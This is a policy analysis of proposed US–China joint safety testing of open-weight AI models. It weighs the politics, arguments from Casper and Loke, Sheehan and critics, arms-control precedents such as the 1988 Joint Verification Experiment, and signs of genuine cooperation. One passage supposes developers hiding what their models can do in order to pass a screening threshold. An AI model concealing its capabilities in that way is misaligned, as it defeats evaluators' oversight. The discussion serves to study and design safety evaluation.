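Complaints about distillation grew throughout the year. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote a memo before the May summit accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. In September the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation, and the House committees used it in their investigation. A Chinese developer accused of copying Claude or GPT would be a difficult partner for CAISI, even if it only supplied a prompt or answered questions about its model.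 This is another reason to work with Chinese evaluators that do not sell models.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. The rule would probably not stop a small test, but China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. If the trade truce collapses in January, the United States could also bring back the suspended 50% ownership rule for the Entity List.

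A new Congress takes office in the same month, after Republican losses in the midterm elections. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats were signalling strongly that they would press the administration for stricter export controls on advanced AI chips. Some Democrats also want much tighter control of American developers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development. Democrats may therefore be more willing to support safety testing in general than anything that looks like a concession to China. It is hard to tell how they would vote on joint tests, which could be seen as both.

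Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support. Joint testing would go further than anything agreed then, though a first project could be very small.

### Beijing's position

Chinese officials have consistently supported talks. Guo said in May that the two countries "should work together to promote the development and governance of AI", according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). In Washington, Xi called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI. But these statements are general, and Chinese leaders do not appear to have said publicly whether they would let their institutes test a model with CAISI.

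Beijing also prefers forums in which it has more influence. According to Asia Society, China is trying to route AI governance through the United Nations and a World AI Cooperation Organization that it wants to base in Shanghai. American officials who dislike global regulation would probably prefer the new direct dialogue with China. A joint test run by two institutes would fit that dialogue, but Washington would probably reject a Chinese proposal to run it through the Shanghai organization.

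Chinese objections to American controls set another limit. Wang Yi said in May that a stable relationship requires each side to respect the other's "right to development", and Beijing sees chip restrictions as an attack on its development. Beijing has not made the AI talks conditional on lifting the restrictions, and Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety when he met Trump three days after the November rules. But a testing project could be easy to suspend if Beijing wanted to show displeasure without affecting trade.

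China's State Council has directed the country to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", a phrase the House committees quote. The committees also cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap technology exports with a "high-stickiness" ecosystem that keeps users dependent. Chinese officials would presumably describe the same policy as sharing technology with poorer countries. Under either description, China wants foreigners to adopt its models, which gives it some reason to let foreigners test them.

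According to the same House report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. The effect on joint testing would depend on the form of the restriction. If China only stopped foreigners from using hosted services, evaluators could still download weights. If it stopped developers from publishing the weights of their best models, the existing files would remain available but would soon be out of date. Suppose Kimi K3.1 Pro, published in November 2026, were the last strong Chinese model with open weights. If the length of tasks that the best models can complete kept doubling every four months, the best models of November 2027 could complete tasks eight times as long, while Kimi would have improved only as much as better tools and further training allowed.

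Alibaba has already kept Qwen4-Max closed without any known government order. A general restriction on releasing weights would fit poorly with the State Council's wish for international influence, so Beijing may well decide against one or restrict only models with dangerous cyber abilities, which are the ones American evaluators most want to test. Chinese institutes could still obtain those models, but CAISI would need permission from a Chinese developer or ministry. Joint testing would then depend on confidential access, which open weights were supposed to make unnecessary.

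## A first step towards trust, or a show of cooperation

Supporters of contact between the US and China hope that testing public models would make it easier to agree on access to private ones later. Sceptics expect both governments to announce a harmless exercise and go no further. Few people on either side have written about joint tests of open-weight models, so most of the arguments come from a wider debate about US–China talks on AI.

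### Three arguments for

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is joining the Harvard Kennedy School, and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, made the argument most specific to open-weight models in The Wire China in June 2026. It has four premises:

1. Both governments want a thriving open-weight industry. The US AI Action Plan endorses open models, and China has made them part of its industrial strategy.
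2. Serious incidents involving powerful open-weight models would probably turn the public in both countries against that industry.
3. The models cross borders through channels that nobody can fully monitor. China blocks Hugging Face, yet 41% of the models that people download from it come from Chinese companies.
4. Researchers anywhere can check whether an open-weight model meets a standard, without having to trust its developer.

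They conclude that open-weight models are a practical place for the two countries to start cooperating on AI. They propose a technical working group that meets regularly, then shared standards for high-risk open-weight models, and perhaps later red lines that also cover closed models.

The fourth premise is the strongest, but it covers only what can be checked after release. Anyone can download a model and test what it can do and how it responds to an attack, but they can't reliably tell from the weights whether the developer tested it properly before release. A standard that required such testing would therefore still depend on trust. The first premise is true, but the two governments also have conflicting aims. Casper and Loke acknowledge that Beijing values open models partly because they make American chip controls less effective, and that either side may be tempted to "weaponize safety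 standards".

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking for himself, made a different case in July. He assumes that each government will act on AI safety only when its own interests require it, that nobody yet knows how to keep increasingly powerful AI safe, and that leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume the worst. He concludes that the two countries probably can't agree on binding rules but should exchange approaches to testing, so that each builds safer systems and has a better idea of what the other is doing. He would even want an adversary to adopt a technique that made its models 25% safer and 2% more capable.

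Sheehan doesn't think this requires trust. The Americans can't simply believe a Chinese official who claims to take a risk "very seriously", but a detailed conversation will often reveal how much thought and work has gone into the problem. He wants each side to gain confidence in the other's understanding, not in its intentions. A joint test could build that confidence even if the two governments remained as suspicious as before.

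Other writers would make common safety tests a condition of market access. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University argued for this in Tech Policy Press in July, and Just Security published a similar proposal after the release of Kimi K3. The argument runs as follows:

1. Companies benefit from using foreign models. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for over a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models.
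2. Governments will cut off that access if they think the models are dangerous, and both have begun to do so.
3. Neutral tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control can separate dangerous models from those that are merely foreign.

The conclusion is that a country should admit any model that passes screening, wherever it comes from. Just Security expects China to dislike American screening but notes that China already screens every model offered to its public, though for political content.

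A joint test could supply some of the methods for such a scheme. But granting market access requires a pass mark, and a joint test does not. If the mark depended on ability, developers would have a reason to hide what their models can do. If it depended on refusals, users could remove the refusals after the model had passed. American companies that compete with cheap Chinese models would also have an interest in where regulators set the mark.

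None of these authors calls for exactly the joint test this reference covers. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, comes closer. She calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation, along with joint or parallel exercises on AI risks.

### When a cheap step carries information

A confidence-building measure is a limited, usually non-binding step that rivals take to reduce mistrust or the risk of misreading each other. It works best when it gives each side new evidence. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. Members could photograph troops instead of relying on statements about their movements.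 Relations got worse despite the treaty, and the United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

A step by a rival is informative only if a sincere rival is more likely to take it than an insincere one. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance that a sincere rival takes the step ÷ chance that an insincere rival takes it)

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing seriously wants to reduce AI risks, and a 70% chance that it only wants to look responsible. The table shows how three events would change that estimate. The probabilities are invented to illustrate the rule.

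| What the official sees | Chance if Beijing is serious | Chance if it wants only the appearance | New estimate that it is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| China agrees to a joint test | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| China refuses | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| A Chinese team publishes a result that embarrasses a Chinese developer | 60% | 10% | 72% |

Agreeing to the test hardly changes the estimate of Beijing's sincerity, because an insincere government would agree too. Refusing changes it more, because agreeing is so easy. Publishing embarrassing results changes it most, though it costs almost no money. A Chinese official could estimate Washington's sincerity in the same way.

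Small steps can also be informative when they are hard to fake. According to a commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment in May, the Americans brought technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted looser export controls. A joint test would be harder to fake, because a government that sent only diplomats could not produce any logs. Evaluators who can explain why a token limit changed a score have clearly run the tests, whatever their government intends.

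Sometimes neither side has much reason to deceive the other. Bucknall and colleagues write that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war. An American team that showed Chinese evaluators how to protect AI agents from hijacking would be doing something similar, and the evaluators could test the advice themselves.

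The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment is a close historical parallel to a joint test. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but disagreement over how to measure explosions had held up its ratification. Each country therefore let the other's scientists bring instruments to one of its nuclear tests, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. Washington hoped to persuade Moscow to accept its preferred method, CORRTEX, according to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). CORRTEX measured the size of an explosion by how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. According to press reports cited in van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), CORRTEX put the Nevada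 explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons and Soviet seismologists put it at 140. The two governments then agreed on verification rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990. It allowed on-site measurement of explosions above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection above 35, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet Dec 2024* (2017). The comparison with AI is imperfect because the experiment served a treaty that both sides had already signed and gave each of them access to a secret military site, while a joint test of DeepSeek and Beam would do neither. An article in War on the Rocks calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic", since verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

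### A test that costs nothing

No critic appears to have specifically attacked joint tests of open-weight models. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel, supports talks but sets out the case Washington hawks make against them. Both governments may have reasons "to want to talk but do nothing". Talks could let them add an agreed item to an otherwise contentious summit document, look like a "responsible power", or delay binding rules.

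Testing public models would suit such a government well, because it would not have to reveal anything it wanted to hide. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also been open about wanting to set an example. In the November speech where he said he expected an exchange of testing practices, he also said the two countries needed to show that rivals could compete and still lead responsibly, according to The Straits Times. A government can want both a good display and a useful result, but if the display is enough for its purposes, it has little reason to risk an awkward result.

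The information from joint testing comes from what the teams find and publish. The critics are right that announcing the tests would reveal almost nothing, but wrong to assume that the results must be just as uninformative.

Kimmel also asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for US–China talks. Seven were former US officials with experience of dialogues with China, and six worked on unofficial dialogues or AI safety. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The panel was small and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but its ratings are a reason not to expect too much. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats were among the topics that rated well on feasibility and value combined, but they are also where the teams could share the fewest test questions. An easy first test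 would therefore probably avoid some of the risks that most need attention.

### A test that binds no one

China or the United States could abandon a joint test at any time, and Kimmel gives several examples of how easily such arrangements fail. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks. During the spy-balloon incident of 2023, the Chinese military did not connect a call that the US defence secretary made on a crisis line. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to support hacking to steal business secrets for commercial advantage. That agreement did not last, partly because neither would trust the other to judge what counted as intent.

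A joint test would survive a political quarrel somewhat better than a hotline. If Beijing suspended it after the teams had published their tasks, software and logs, anyone could still use them. The personal contacts might last too. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada in 1988, thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. But nobody can measure how much such contacts are worth in a crisis, and they cannot force a government to answer a call.

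Other critics fear that talks will bind the United States too much. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomes conversation but opposes binding limits on AI. It cites two treaties as warnings. Japan withdrew from the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934, after the other members had spent years planning their fleets around its limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. In both cases, R Street argues, the countries that kept their word lost out. It is also wary of commitments that "look like deliverables from a summit".

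This criticism hardly applies to a first joint test, because neither country would promise to stop building anything. A Chinese laboratory that trained a secret model during the test would break no agreement and gain no advantage from American restraint. The concern would become more serious if the test grew into a market-access rule or a limit on development. R Street mainly objects to that gradual expansion, so an American negotiator could answer much of the objection by stating in the protocol that the results create no obligation to restrict a model. That statement would confirm the other critics' complaint that the test binds no one, but a first test can still be useful.

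### A substitute for harder steps

The 1988 experiment also gives sceptics their best historical evidence. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations used the long dispute over measuring large explosions to delay a complete ban on nuclear testing. CORRTEX needed a cable beside an announced explosion, so it could not detect secret tests and would have been useless for policing a ban. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon job, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this as an advantage, because the more time they spent on irrelevant methods, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for a ban.

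Van der Vink and Paine wanted a ban, so they had a reason to see delay as sabotage. Gaffney opposed one, which makes his account harder to dismiss. With AI, the two governments could similarly spend years comparing hijacking rates on downloaded models and cite that work whenever somebody asked about testing before release, limits on autonomous agents, or the duty to report incidents.

But an easy step can displace a harder one only if the harder one is possible. Sheehan considers binding agreements a bonus because he doubts that the two governments could reach any now. Brookings would leave red lines and restrictions on releasing models until after "a gradual process of confidence-building". The nuclear history also only partly supports the charge of stalling. Congress imposed a temporary halt on American tests in 1992, four years after the experiment. Van der Vink and Paine themselves write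 that Soviet and American acceptance of intrusive verification created a political basis for monitoring a complete ban.

Negotiators can reduce the danger by discussing easy and hard steps together. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, proposes five goals for the talks. One is a working group in which each side would explain how it uses testing. Another is to define what kind of threat from frontier AI would justify slowing development. With both on the agenda, negotiators could not easily use success on testing as an excuse to avoid the harder question.

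Chinese officials might also ask for something in return, such as looser controls on chips. The Carnegie Endowment commentary that described the Geneva talks rejects that trade, and so does Sheehan. He argues that a country which works on safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly, and that if a trade is all Beijing wants, the Americans should walk away. Testing public models partly avoids this problem, because it gives so little away that neither side can reasonably demand much for taking part.

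### A lopsided choice of models

The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, while the strongest American models are closed. Beijing could complain that the test exposed China's best models to scrutiny but not America's. Critics in Washington could complain that it gave Chinese products free publicity and revealed little about the frontier, because open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Relations are already tense enough for these complaints to matter. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the university's security-studies centre, describes growing strategic mistrust even as both governments take AI safety more seriously, and mentions the debate in Washington that followed Kimi K3.

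The teams could add OpenAI's gpt-oss, derivatives of Meta's Llama, and Reflection's Beam 1.0. This would let them test equal numbers of American and Chinese models with the same attacks. It would also help them find out whether a weakness is specific to Chinese models or common to open-weight models, which CAISI's 2025 assessment of DeepSeek left unclear. But the models would not be equally important. A Chinese evaluator who wanted to know what the best American AI could do would learn little from a model as old as gpt-oss.

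The test would be more balanced if Chinese evaluators could run the same public tasks on a closed American model through its ordinary service. Shanghai AI Laboratory has already tested several such models, but MacCarthy notes that American companies do not officially offer theirs to users in China. A company could give a named team permission for a limited period, leaving its filters and monitoring on and revealing no weights. American evaluators could run the tasks in the same way. Because the permission would be a real concession, though a small one, it would be a stronger signal to Beijing than another test of gpt-oss.

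The imbalance may also change. MacCarthy wrote in July that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. Alibaba has since kept Qwen4-Max closed, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are open-weight. If other Chinese companies followed Alibaba, the two countries' open-weight models would be more evenly matched, but a joint test would cover less of what either country's AI could do.

### How to tell substance from show

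Without agreed criteria, almost any meeting can count as progress. The 2024 Geneva talks produced no joint statement, project or rules, yet Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* calls holding them "a meaningful step". But the two views of joint testing lead to different predictions, and outsiders could check at least five of them.

| What to watch | What would support the "first step" view | What would support the "show" view |
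|---|---|---|
| A common protocol | Both institutes publish the tasks, settings and scoring rule before they test | The governments announce shared principles and publish no files |
| Replication | Each team publishes its own scores and logs, and they explain the differences | They publish one agreed figure or a short summary |
| Unwelcome findings | Each government lets its evaluators report serious flaws in its own country's models | Reports criticise only the other country's models, or never appear |
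| A developer's response | A developer fixes a flaw, and its next model does better on tasks it has never seen | Developers advertise the good results and ignore the rest |
| Non-public access | One side lets the other test something private | The teams repeat the public test each year and go no further |

Publishing a protocol would be weak evidence of sincerity, because it takes so little effort and much of the material is already public. Failure to publish one would be much stronger evidence that the cooperation is only for show. Replication is harder to fake, since each team can use the weights to check the other's transcripts.

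Unwelcome findings would be the best early evidence of real cooperation, provided that they mattered. If Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that an obsolete Qwen model was easy to hijack, nobody in Beijing would mind much. A similar report about GLM-5.3 would matter more because companies are using that model. On the American side, CAISI could report that Beam 1.0 was easier to hijack than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which would be awkward for the Commerce Secretary, who has claimed that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

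Governments sometimes suppress data that their rival is willing to release. After the 1988 experiment, Washington refused to publish Soviet measurements, according to van der Vink and Paine. A Soviet deputy foreign minister said Moscow had suggested releasing them, but the American negotiator said the two sides had never agreed to do so. Evaluators could guard against this by setting a publication date in advance and posting a hash of each team's results as soon as testing ends. If a government then blocked the report, everyone would know that finished results existed.

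A long run of reports with no findings that embarrass the team's own government would also be suspicious. If each honest report independently had a 50% chance of containing such a finding, the chance of five in a row without one would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Readers could not tell which report had left something out, but they would have good reason to doubt the series.

A developer's response is harder to interpret, because companies release new models every few months anyway. The evidence would be stronger if the developer cited the joint report and the improvement appeared on held-back tasks. Even then, it might show only that testing works, not that joint testing adds anything. The strongest evidence would be a developer ignoring a warning from CAISI alone, then acting when a Chinese laboratory confirmed it.

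Non-public access could begin on a small scale. A developer that planned to publish its weights anyway could admit the joint team shortly beforehand, as Z.ai did with its security partners for GLM-5.3, and would risk losing only a short period of secrecy. An American company would first need lawyers to check the export rules. Non-public access would most directly support the idea of a first step, since Casper and Loke hope that work on open-weight models will eventually lead to red lines for closed ones. If such access never happened, their hope would look mistaken. Sheehan's argument would still hold, because he wants each side to understand the other's methods, and a good public test could achieve that.

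Supporters should also accept a deadline, because without one they can always claim that the next step is coming soon. The American and Soviet leaders agreed on the nuclear experiment in December 1987, the first explosion followed eight months later, and the US Senate approved the treaty in September 1990. AI models become outdated much faster than nuclear weapons, so it seems reasonable to expect published results within a year of an agreement and some form of private access within another year.

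Missing the deadline would not prove bad faith, because the fragmented bureaucracies that Asia Society describes could also stall the project. CAISI might lose its staff, or a laboratory might not get authorisation from any Chinese ministry to continue. Observers could partly tell bad faith from bureaucratic delay by checking whether the governments had given the teams money, people and written permission to publish.
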